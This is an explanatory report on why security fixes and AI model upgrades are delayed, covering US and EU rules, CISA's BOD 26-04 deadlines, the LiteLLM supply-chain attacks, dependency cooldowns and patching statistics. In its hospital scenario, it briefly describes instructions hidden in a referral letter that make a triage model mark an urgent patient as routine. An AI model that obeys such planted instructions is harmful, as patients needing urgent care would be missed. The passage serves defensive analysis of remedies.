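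In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance for US banks on the models they use. The agencies expected people independent of a model's developers to validate it before use and after material changes, even if the bank had purchased it. A bank that wanted to upgrade a fraud-detection model might have to wait for its reviewers, but not for a regulator's approval. In April 2026, the US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI. A bank may still put a new language model through the same validation, but SR 26-2 does not require it to.

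| Rule | What triggers new work | Who does the work | How long it takes | Treatment of security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The manufacturer, then FDA | FDA's goal is 90 days, plus preparation and any time on hold | Usually exempt if nothing else changes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose | The provider, sometimes with an independent body | No fixed period | No general exemption |
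| EU Annex 11 | Any change to a computerised system | The medicine manufacturer | The company decides | Not exempt, but the draft revision calls for prompt patching |
| US bank guidance | A material change to a model | Bank staff or outside experts independent of the developers | The bank decides | No general exemption, but generative AI is outside the current guidance |

### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

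CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026 to make federal agencies fix high-risk vulnerabilities faster while letting them put off low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Civilian agencies must comply by law, but *BOD 26-04* (CISA, 2026) excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. Under the previous directive, agencies generally had 14 days to fix a flaw in the KEV catalogue, or six months if its CVE was old.

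The new deadlines depend on four factors:

- **Exposure:** whether someone outside the agency's network can reach the vulnerable system.
- **Known exploitation:** whether the flaw's CVE is in the KEV catalogue.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack.
- **Impact:** whether a successful attacker gains total or only partial control of the system.

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, and each agency has to determine exposure for itself. The four factors give 16 combinations. The table shows eight of them, based on Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and reporting by Cybersecurity Dive.

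| Exposed | In KEV catalogue | Automatable | Attacker's control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
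| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the recommended steps are to identify the affected systems within two hours of the flaw's entry in the KEV catalogue, collect evidence before patching, and report the findings within 72 hours. Staff collect the evidence first because some of it exists only in a computer's memory and would be lost if the computer were switched off.

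"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be a long way off. CISA therefore allows agencies to leave some known flaws open until then.

A deadline can also change after it has started to run. It shortens if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, and it can lengthen if an agency takes the system off the public internet. Published accounts differ on KEV flaws that give total control. Tenable lists three days for all of them, whether or not outsiders can reach the system, whereas Cybersecurity Dive reports longer deadlines for systems that aren't exposed. If Tenable is right, taking a system off the internet would not give the agency more time to fix those flaws.

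CISA tried the categories on data from one large agency. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities would have to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. The other 39% would have deadlines of 14 or 60 days.

Other agencies may have a different mix, and even 1% could mean frequent emergencies. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA official Chris Butera told reporters that agencies should be able to meet them. CISA plans to review the deadlines annually and may shorten them.

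Before December, agencies were already getting deadlines of a few days. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an urgent order about PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

A three-day deadline is hardest to meet when no working patch exists. Cybersecurity Dive notes that an agency might then have to disconnect the system. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and criticised CISA for not addressing flaws that have no patch. CISA does invite agencies to contact it about "special use cases" in which a patch would be very difficult to install.

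The Langflow flaw of March 2026 would probably have been in the three-day class on any exposed system. CISA's deadline of 8 April fell before the stable fix was released, and a three-day deadline would have expired even earlier, by 3 April.

The directive covers AI software such as Langflow just as it covers any other program. It doesn't help much with weaknesses in a model's behaviour, because CISA's classification relies on CVEs, which such weaknesses seldom have. An agency could meet all of the directive's deadlines while still using an old model that is much easier to manipulate than its successor.

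### Cloud services and products sold in the EU

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, has adopted matching rules. FedRAMP (2026) announced on 16 June that all certified services must follow its new vulnerability rules from 7 December 2026, almost six months earlier than it had planned. Until 7 March 2027, a provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which all agencies will be told about. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

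FedRAMP is stricter than CISA about automation, since providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. It is more flexible about the remedy, since a provider doesn't have to remove a flaw completely if it has reduced the danger enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. For flaws in the KEV catalogue, providers must follow CISA's timelines unless they have valid technical reasons not to.

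These rules could speed up fixes for agencies that use AI models through a certified cloud service, because the provider has to repair the software around the model. They don't require an agency to replace an old model with a new one. But FedRAMP requires providers to respond to vulnerabilities beyond those in the KEV catalogue, so it might be able to treat a serious weakness in a model as a vulnerability.

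The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices, not on their customers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

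Manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. This should help customers who put off updates because they fear other changes. A model developer could rarely deliver a fix for a weakness in the model's behaviour separately from other changes, and would probably be exempt under the "technically feasible" condition.

The Act requires products, where appropriate, to install security updates automatically by default, but users can postpone updates or turn automatic installation off. It doesn't apply to medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

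### A hospital device with a vulnerable model

Suppose a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian federal agency, uses a program that reads referral letters and marks the patients who need to be seen urgently. The FDA has cleared the program through a 510(k). The program runs an open-weight language model on a server inside the hospital, using separate serving software. Researchers then discover that a flaw in the serving software lets an attacker take over the server, and that instructions hidden in a letter can make the model mark an urgent patient as routine.

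| | Flaw in the serving software | Weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Corrected code | A different or retrained model |
| CVE | Yes | Probably not |
| CISA deadline | Possibly 3 days | None |
| New 510(k) | Probably not, if nothing else changes | Probably, unless an authorised plan covers the change |

The flaw in the serving software gets a CVE. If attackers exploit the flaw and CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, the hospital has three days to fix it, on Tenable's reading of the directive. The hospital depends on the device's manufacturer for a patch. The manufacturer corrects the code, confirms that the program still marks letters the same way, documents the change and releases the patch, which doesn't need FDA clearance. If this takes two weeks, the hospital may have to disconnect the server and have staff sort the letters by hand, or ask CISA how to proceed.

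To fix the model's weakness, the manufacturer finds a newer model that resists the hidden instructions. The newer model also marks some ordinary letters differently, so the manufacturer can't say the change affects only cybersecurity. The change might introduce errors that delay someone's treatment, and its purpose is to mitigate a known risk, so the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). Even if it could adapt its prompts in two weeks, as Tursio did, FDA's 90 days would bring the total to more than three months, not counting clinical tests. No CISA deadline requires anyone to act in the meantime.

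The manufacturer could avoid most of this delay if it had an authorised change control plan that covered retraining the model to resist hidden instructions. The manufacturer would then follow the protocol, run the agreed tests and release the model if it passed. Switching to another developer's model would probably fall outside such a plan.

It might also be quicker to add a filter that removes suspicious instructions before the model reads a letter. FDA's exemption may apply if the manufacturer can show that the filter doesn't affect genuine letters. This could be difficult, because a doctor might write "ignore my previous letter, the patient is worse", and a filter that deleted the sentence could hide an emergency.

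A manufacturer whose device uses a model hosted by the model's developer could also lose that model before FDA clears a replacement. Anthropic, for example, gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but FDA's goal for reviewing a 510(k) is 90 days, so a manufacturer that started work only when it received the notice could run out of time. Automatic redirection to another model would be worse, because the cleared device would start using a model that neither the manufacturer nor FDA had assessed. A manufacturer can avoid both problems by running the model itself, but then it also has to install every fix itself.

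CISA's directive would not bind a private hospital, although CISA encourages others to adopt its approach. The manufacturer would have the same obligations to FDA whether or not the directive applied to the hospital.

### When the law really requires a delay

An organisation that says regulation prevents it from upgrading may be right, but it should be able to name the rule and the change that triggers it. For a security-only patch to a US medical device, FDA's guidance gives little reason to wait once the manufacturer has tested the patch. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that delays such a patch to get a new 510(k) clearance is usually being more cautious than FDA expects. A manufacturer that is unsure about a particular change can ask FDA.

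Annex 11 and the former US bank guidance are different. They require a company to control or validate changes but do not make it wait for an outside decision, so the company determines how long the work takes. If validation takes six months because three people do all of it, the company could shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers or by reserving the fullest checks for the riskiest changes.

Replacing the model in a cleared medical device is the clearest case of the law delaying an upgrade. FDA's exemption requires the manufacturer to show that a security change has no other effect. Manufacturers can often show this for a few corrected lines of code, but would rarely have grounds to claim it for a new model, since Xu and Wu found regressions in every upgrade they tested.

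The extra review is justified because a model that resists hidden instructions but overlooks urgent patients more often could do more harm than the attack it prevents. But the review takes just as long when the old model is dangerous. A change control plan moves much of the review earlier, so a manufacturer that wants to fix its model quickly has to plan for security retraining before it knows what the weakness will be.

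## Staffing, dependencies and the case for waiting

Even when no regulator is involved and the new version has passed its tests, somebody in the organisation still has to find the systems that need the upgrade, take responsibility for them, fit the work in among other fixes and get permission to interrupt a service. Some organisations also wait on purpose. A new release can be faulty or even malicious, and a company that waits a few days may learn of the problem from others who installed it sooner.

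### Where an update gets stuck

An organisation can't upgrade a system it doesn't know it has. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, followed two organisations that patched hospital servers in Australia. The teams kept no shared online record of the servers, so they had to wait for each other for up-to-date details. AI makes an inventory harder to keep, because employees can start using a tool without asking anyone. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 650 security leaders. Of these, 90% said they had visibility into their company's AI, but 59% had found or suspected unapproved AI tools, so at least 49% gave both answers. A provider's billing records can show which models a company's own accounts have called,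 but not the models inside other vendors' products or those that employees reach through personal accounts.

Someone also has to be responsible for replacing an old version. In the Australian study, people sometimes stopped work because they didn't know whom to contact about an error or who was handling a related task. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. Only 30% of teams had a dedicated role or group for AI threats. Of those teams, 43% fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. The role may not be the cause, since a company that can afford a specialist can probably afford more engineers too.

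The owner usually has a queue of other fixes. According to the Cyentia Institute's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), the median organisation fixes about 10% of its software flaws each month. If a company had 1,000 open flaws and fixed 100 a month in order of arrival, a new one would wait ten months. Companies therefore rank flaws by severity, and nearly half of large enterprises set aside findings that nobody has confirmed, according to Zorz's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026). An upgrade to a safer model version seldom has a severity score that would move it up the list.

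Figures on the age of open flaws can make a company look slower to fix them than it is. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, gives a range of 86% to 97% for 1,293 firms. Suppose a company discovers 100 serious flaws a month, fixes 90 of them after a week and never fixes the other ten. After three years, about 87% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old, because the unfixed flaws accumulate while the rest are counted for only a week.

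Next, the new version has to work with everything around it. A self-hosted model usually runs on several layers of software that need compatible versions of one another. A release of the serving program vLLM requires particular versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch, which needs a compatible version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips. CUDA needs a recent enough driver. A one-line security fix in vLLM can therefore force a team to replace the driver and restart a machine that other applications share. Search systems have a similar problem with embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar texts. Lists from different models aren't comparable, so a company that replaces its embedding model has to reprocess all its documents.

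In the Linux Foundation survey, 60% of respondents said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components their code depends on, and 16% said the opposite. The most common reason respondents gave for postponing fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%).

Many organisations allow changes only at set times. The hospital servers usually had a four-hour window, and a patch that needed several restarts could overrun it. One server's window coincided with its full backup, which slowed the patching. In 2019 the health agency also banned changes from 15 November to 3 December. The teams postponed November's patches until the ban ended and skipped December's. Staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month redoing schedules that had moved off the standard dates.

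Switching to another hosted model needs no restart, but a company's freeze on system changes may still cover it. The provider doesn't have to follow the freeze. Google, for example, redirected Gemini 2.5 traffic to newer models from 1 December 2026, a time of year when many retailers avoid changing their systems.

A customer that buys a model through a cloud platform may also have to wait for the platform to offer it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Microsoft began offering it as a preview through its Azure cloud a week later. The customer could buy directly from the developer instead, but that may mean a new contract and another security review, which can take longer than the wait.

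A cautious team wants to be able to reverse an upgrade that fails. With ordinary software, it can often reinstall the old version or restore a backup, unless the new version has converted stored data to a format the old one can't read. With a hosted model, it can switch back to the old model until the provider retires it. If Anthropic gives its minimum notice of 60 days, a customer that switches ten days after the notice has 50 days to switch back, and one that switches on the last day has almost none. A team that fears an irreversible failure therefore has a reason to upgrade early.

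### What security leaders and patching records report

In October 2026 the security company Chainguard published a survey of 1,300 security leaders, announced in *Nine in Ten Security Leaders Say AI Attacks Have Changed Their Job*. Chainguard sells software components that it keeps patched, so it benefits if customers believe patching is difficult. Wakefield Research ran the survey online in ten countries in September. All respondents were directors or above, and most worked for companies with at least 500 employees.

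In *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, Poireault (2026) reports that 66% of respondents at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more said they knowingly left high or critical vulnerabilities unpatched "at least sometimes", compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million. The larger companies' main obstacles were disruption to operations (48%) and revenue-generating work that took priority (46%). Smaller companies most often mentioned difficulty testing patches (59%).

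Large companies have more systems and therefore more chances to leave something unpatched, so the difference between 66% and 27% doesn't show that they are more careless. If every company had a 1% chance of leaving each serious flaw unpatched, a company with 31 such flaws would have a 27% chance of leaving at least one unpatched, and a company with 108 would have a 66% chance. Having three and a half times as many flaws would account for the whole difference. The word "knowingly" also matters, because a company with a poor inventory can truthfully deny leaving anything unpatched on purpose.

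*66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) puts the figure for all respondents at 54%. It quotes Sharon Hagi, chief security officer of Finite State, who argues that the problem is larger because most companies don't know exactly which components their products contain. Finite State sells a tool for identifying those components, but the argument is sound for any survey that asks people about flaws they know of. Hagi also cites the survey's finding that only 19% of organisations could, by their leaders' estimates, patch a newly discovered zero-day within a day.

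Dissanayake and colleagues had better evidence for a much smaller group. They studied an Australian state health agency that had hired an American company to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Its policy allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its installation. The researchers analysed minutes of patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021 and attended 66 meetings. Of the 232 completed tasks in the minutes, 132 were late and 57 were on time. The researchers excluded the rest, for instance because a date was missing.

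The researchers found 417 reasons for the 132 delays, or about three per task:

| Reason | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, customers and vendors | 24.9% |
| Late reports, server details or other information | 16.8% |
| Complexity of the patches | 13.7% |
| Work that needed a human expert | 13.4% |
| Too few staff, too little time or inadequate equipment | 9.6% |
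| Approvals, holidays and bans on changes | 7.4% |
| Limits on interrupting a service | 6.0% |

More than 40% of the reasons for delay involved waiting for somebody else to act or send something. In one case, staff expected to replace an old web browser on some servers within a week. They raised the task in June 2018, and in October they were still checking whether anyone had approved the contractor's price. They finished in May 2019, nearly 11 months after the task began.

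The two sources' figures on disruption measure different things, so they may not conflict. Almost half of the large companies in Chainguard's survey mentioned disruption, while it made up only 6% of the reasons in the hospital records. Fear of disruption could also appear in the minutes as poor coordination, because the teams often spent weeks waiting for hospitals to approve an interruption. A security leader might describe that wait as a decision to protect operations, even if the engineer only knew that an e-mail had gone unanswered.

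The study covers one health service and ordinary software, and it leaves out 36 unfinished tasks, which may have included some of the longest delays. Even so, more staff would address only part of the problem it describes. Chainguard reports that 40% of respondents had hired security staff in response to their difficulties, but a new engineer would still have to wait for the hospital's approval.

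### Faulty updates: CrowdStrike

Administrators who hesitate over a new release often have a bad experience in mind. The best-known recent example came from CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a small file of new detection rules. The file made CrowdStrike's program read beyond the data it had received, which crashed the machines, and many crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers by then. Staff often had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

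A delay of two hours would have prevented the damage. Many customers thought they already had a delay because they had chosen to stay one or two versions behind on CrowdStrike's program. But that setting didn't apply to the detection rule files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control over when they receive these files. A customer that delays them goes without detection of the newest attacks in the meantime.

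### Malicious updates: LiteLLM

An attacker who takes over a vendor's release process can send malware to every customer that upgrades promptly. This happened twice in 2026 to the gateway program LiteLLM. Developers download it more than 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the first attack to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised Trivy, which exposed a key for publishing new releases. On 24 March the attackers used that access to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malware ran on installation, collected passwords and keys, and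 sent them to a remote server.

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) gives 40 minutes. The security consultancy lilMONSTER, citing PyPI's report, says PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after two hours and 32 minutes. The second figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI controlled the downloads. The figure of 2,500 organisations comes from the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed which organisations might have been exposed but did not confirm that each one lost data.

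Luck helped end the attack quickly. According to Trend Micro, a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself until the infected machine stopped working, which is how people noticed it. Better-written malware could have stayed hidden for longer.

The attack of 21 October is better documented, in LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The attackers published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23, an hour and 43 minutes after publication. The release's Docker images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attackers were testing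 which of Amazon's AI models stolen credentials could access.

Pressure to release fixes faster contributed to the attack. LiteLLM normally requires releases to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to issue releases and bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen several people's access tokens and used one to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker also had an owner's token and could have removed the rule anyway.

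### Dependency cooldowns

A dependency cooldown is a rule that stops an organisation's installation tool from installing a new release until it reaches a minimum age. If the minimum is three days, the tool keeps using the previous release until then. If somebody discovers malware in the new release on the first day and it is removed, the organisation never installs it. The software developer Willison (2026) called cooldowns "our best defense right now" against this kind of attack. A one-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases.

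Cooldowns fail against attacks that take longer than the waiting period to discover. In February 2024, an attacker hid a back door in a release of XZ Utils, a compression program found on most Linux systems. An engineer discovered it almost five weeks later, while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. A one-week cooldown would have made no difference. An attacker might also add a malicious file to an older release already past the minimum age. According to Willison, PyPI now makes this harder by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

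The main objection to a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. With a seven-day cooldown, a Langflow customer would have installed the stable fix on 20 April 2026 instead of 13 April, although attackers had been trying to exploit the flaw since March.

Some tools therefore exempt security updates from the waiting period. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes upgrades to developers, applies its cooldown only to routine updates. The exemption depends on an advisory to identify urgent updates, so it wouldn't help when developers publish a fix without one, as Langflow's maintainers did for a week in March. The tool should also use an independent database to identify urgent updates, because an attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

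Another objection is that a cooldown relies on someone else installing the release first. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, acknowledged in a footnote that their advice to wait would be much less effective if everyone followed it. Security firms reduce this problem by automatically scanning new releases, since they can find some malware before any customer runs it. They are less likely to find an ordinary bug that appears only in real use.

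### Calculating the best delay

Whether to wait depends on two risks that change in opposite directions. The longer a customer waits, the more likely an attack on the old version becomes, and the more likely it is that somebody else discovers any fault in the new one. A simple estimate of the expected cost of waiting t days is

cost(t) = a·t·A + b·e^(−t/τ)·B

Here a is the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw, and A is the loss it would cause. Similarly, b is the chance that the update is bad, and B is the loss from installing a bad one. The constant τ is the number of days after which about 37% of bad updates are still undiscovered.

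Each extra day of waiting adds a·A to the expected cost of an attack. It also reduces the expected cost of a bad update, but by less each day. The total is lowest when the two changes are equal, which happens at

t = τ · ln(b·B ÷ (a·A·τ)).

Suppose A and B are equal, 2% of updates are bad and τ is five days. The table gives the expected cost, as a percentage of A, for two levels of danger.

| Wait | Daily chance of attack 0.2% | Daily chance of attack 2% |
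|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 day | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 3.5 days | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| 7 days | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| 14 days | 2.9% | 28.1% |

At the lower level of danger, the best wait is 3.5 days, which reduces the expected loss only slightly, from 2.0% to 1.7%. Waiting longer than about eight days is worse than installing at once. At the higher level, the customer should install immediately, and a week's delay makes the expected loss about seven times as high.

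The relative size of the losses matters as much as the probabilities. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if a bad update would do more than half as much damage as an attack. If a bad update would just crash a program, the customer may lose only an hour's work and shouldn't wait, but a malicious update that steals every key on a server could do as much damage as any other break-in.

The best wait also depends on how quickly people discover bad updates. If τ is a tenth of a day, roughly as in the LiteLLM attacks, the best wait at the lower level of danger falls from 3.5 days to 11 hours. Even if a malicious update would do ten times as much damage as an attack on the old version, the best wait is only about 17 hours. A cooldown of a week or more makes sense only for a customer that expects slower discoveries, as with XZ Utils, or faces little danger from the flaws it leaves unpatched.

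The value of a varies greatly between flaws, so a single waiting period for all updates is a poor policy. It is close to zero for the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, but it was far above 2% for a Langflow server open to the internet in March 2026. The formula also treats the danger as constant from the first day, so it overstates the risk of a short wait when attackers still need time to study the fix.

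Beattie and colleagues proposed a slightly different rule in 2002. They recommended patching when the expected cost of a bad patch, which falls over time, equals the expected cost of a break-in, which rises. In general this doesn't minimise the total risk, although they stated that it does. The total is lowest when one cost is falling as fast as the other is rising, which may happen earlier. In the example above, their rule gives a wait of 4.3 days instead of 3.5, which hardly matters. At the higher level of danger, it gives a wait of about 20 hours when the best choice is not to wait, and raises the expected cost from 2.0% to 3.4%.

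Beattie and colleagues also collected data on how often patches went wrong. Of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001, vendors revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of the problems came to light within 17.5 days, but some took much longer, and the average was 64 days. The researchers couldn't measure the chance of a break-in, so they based their advice on the patch data alone. Discoveries of faults slowed noticeably after 10 days and again after 30, so they recommended patching at one of those times.

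Their figures give a similar answer in the formula if the danger is low. With b at 18%, τ at 25 days (which matches their median) and a at 0.2%, the best wait is 32 days. But that assumes a bad patch costs as much as a break-in. If a break-in costs more than about three and a half times as much, the customer should install at once. The 18% probably also overstates the harm, because it includes every revision. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months, although it did no damage for the first four and only later conflicted with another update. Advice to wait 10 or 30 days is therefore hard to defend today for a serious flaw in a system that attackers can reach.

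The formula also applies to a new AI model, but only for faults that other customers would notice. OpenAI took three days to correct the image-encoding error in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a customer that waited 3.5 days would have avoided it. Nobody else is likely to discover a regression in one company's own prompts, so τ is extremely long for such faults and the formula's best wait is zero. Only the company's own tests can reduce that risk, and it can start them on the day the model is released.

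## How long organisations take to install security updates

For a serious flaw in a system that attackers can reach, the calculation above favours installing the fix at once or within a few days, but most organisations take weeks or months. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study by the US telecommunications company Verizon, found that attackers began 31% of data breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This was the most common starting point for the first time.

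The figures below concern ordinary software, not AI models. Most cover only flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, the ones organisations have the strongest reasons to fix quickly.

### Medians of 9, 43 and 87 days

Verizon combined scanning records from more than 13,000 organisations and counted a flaw as fixed only when an organisation had patched every affected machine. By that standard, organisations fixed 26% of the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. They had patched some of the affected machines for another 58%, and none for the remaining 16%. The median time to fix a flaw on every affected machine rose from 32 days to 43.

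Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners and supplied part of Verizon's data, counts each flaw on each machine separately. Its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives a median of only 9 days in both 2024 and 2025 from when the scanner first detected a KEV flaw to when the flaw was closed.

The credit-rating agency Moody's found much longer delays in data from Bitsight, a company that examines other companies' systems from the internet. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives median patching times of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others. Moody's published these figures in October 2026, but the data date from February and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

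The three results are compatible because they measure different things.

| Median | Source | Counting starts when | One case is | Cases never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Qualys | A scanner detects the flaw | One flaw on one machine | Left out |
| 13 days | Qualys | CISA lists the flaw | One flaw on one machine | Left out |
| 43 days | Verizon | A scanner detects the flaw | One flaw on all of a company's machines | Left out |
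| 87 days | Moody's | The flaw becomes public | A flaw visible from the internet | Apparently included |

Unlike the periods above, the one in an earlier edition of Verizon's study starts when the vendor releases the fix. Organisations took 55 days from then to fix half of their critical flaws, according to Telecompetitor's *Verizon data breach report*.

An invented example shows how one set of machines can produce all three medians. Five companies each have two laptops and an internet-facing server, all with the same flaw. The flaw becomes public on day 0, and every company's scanner detects it on day 10. The table shows the day each company patched each machine.

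| Company | First laptop | Second laptop | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 13 | 17 | 53 |
| C | 16 | 19 | 87 |
| D | 18 | 22 | Never |
| E | 21 | 24 | Never |

- **Qualys's method:** The companies patched 13 machines. Counting from day 10, the median machine took 9 days.
- **Verizon's method:** Companies A, B and C finished all their machines 20, 43 and 77 days after detection, so the median is 43 days. D and E never finished and don't count.
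- **Moody's method:** Only the five servers are visible from the internet. Counting from day 0 and including the two unpatched servers, the median is 87 days.

Leaving out the two unpatched servers would reduce the last figure from 87 days to 53.

Counting individual machines rather than whole companies could by itself explain most of the difference between 9 and 43 days. Suppose a company has 20 affected machines, and each unpatched machine has a 50% chance of being patched in any nine-day period, independently of the others. About half of the machines will be patched after 9 days, but the chance that all 20 are patched reaches 50% only after about 44 days, since (1 − 2^(−44/9))^20 ≈ 0.5.

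An attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get into a company's network, so Verizon's 43 days is a better guide to a company's risk than Qualys's 9. Even 43 days is optimistic, because it covers only the flaws that companies finished fixing. Those were only 26% of the total, so the median fix time across all flaws had probably not been reached when the data ended.

### Machines that stay unpatched

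Qualys also published survival curves, which include machines that are still unpatched. They cover about a billion cases over four years, with each year running from November to October. The percentages in the table are measured from the day CISA listed the flaw, while the last two rows are measured from detection and include only closed cases.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
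| Cases (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Median time to close | 11 days | 12 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| Mean time to close | 79.5 days | 48.7 days | 32.0 days | 23.6 days |

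Qualys advises caution about the 2022 figures, because CISA had only just launched the catalogue. Organisations then improved until 2024, but much of that improvement disappeared in 2025.

Qualys describes the 9% of cases still open after a year, about 47 million, as a structural problem that normal work will not resolve. Its own totals give some reason to doubt this. It counts 47.3 million cases from 2025 as open on day 364 and 47.1 million as open when the data ended, which would mean that almost none were fixed after the first year. For 2024, the totals are 15.1 million and 10.7 million. The most likely explanation is that few of the 2025 cases had been on CISA's list for a full year when the data ended, and Qualys counted the newer ones as open on day 364 anyway. If so, the 9% includes some cases that customers were still working on. Qualys says short observation periods make the end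 of the curve look slightly better than it really is, but these totals suggest the opposite. The rise from 27% to 35% at 28 days is more reliable because most cases had been on the list for that long.

Old unpatched flaws are still dangerous. Verizon examined 991 flaws from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue that attackers had used in the past 12 months. It found that attackers used nearly half of them on 96% of days, on average. Four-fifths of these frequently used flaws had received their CVE identifiers before 2024.

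The last machines to be updated can also account for most of a company's exposure. Qualys calculated this for Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, which accumulated about 6,200 machine-days of exposure in the first 23 days after disclosure. The 42% of machines still vulnerable at that point added another 14,600 machine-days, or 70% of the exposure after disclosure.

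### Slower work or more work

Verizon's main explanation for the worse results of 2025 is that organisations had more to fix. The median organisation had 16 different KEV flaws on its systems, compared with 11 in 2024. A rough calculation supports this explanation: 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 both come to about four flaws, so a typical organisation may have fully fixed the same number each year while the total grew. (The calculation is only rough because the percentages cover all organisations together, whereas 11 and 16 are medians.)

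Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders did not slow down at all, because the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Qualys customers also closed more cases, 480 million compared with 285 million.

The steady median is poor evidence for that claim because it leaves out every case that remained open. The survival curve shows that the typical wait increased. Of the cases still open a week after listing, customers closed 55% in the next three weeks in 2024 and 49% in 2025. A smooth curve drawn between the published points suggests that customers took about 12 days to close half of all cases in 2024 and about 17 days in 2025.

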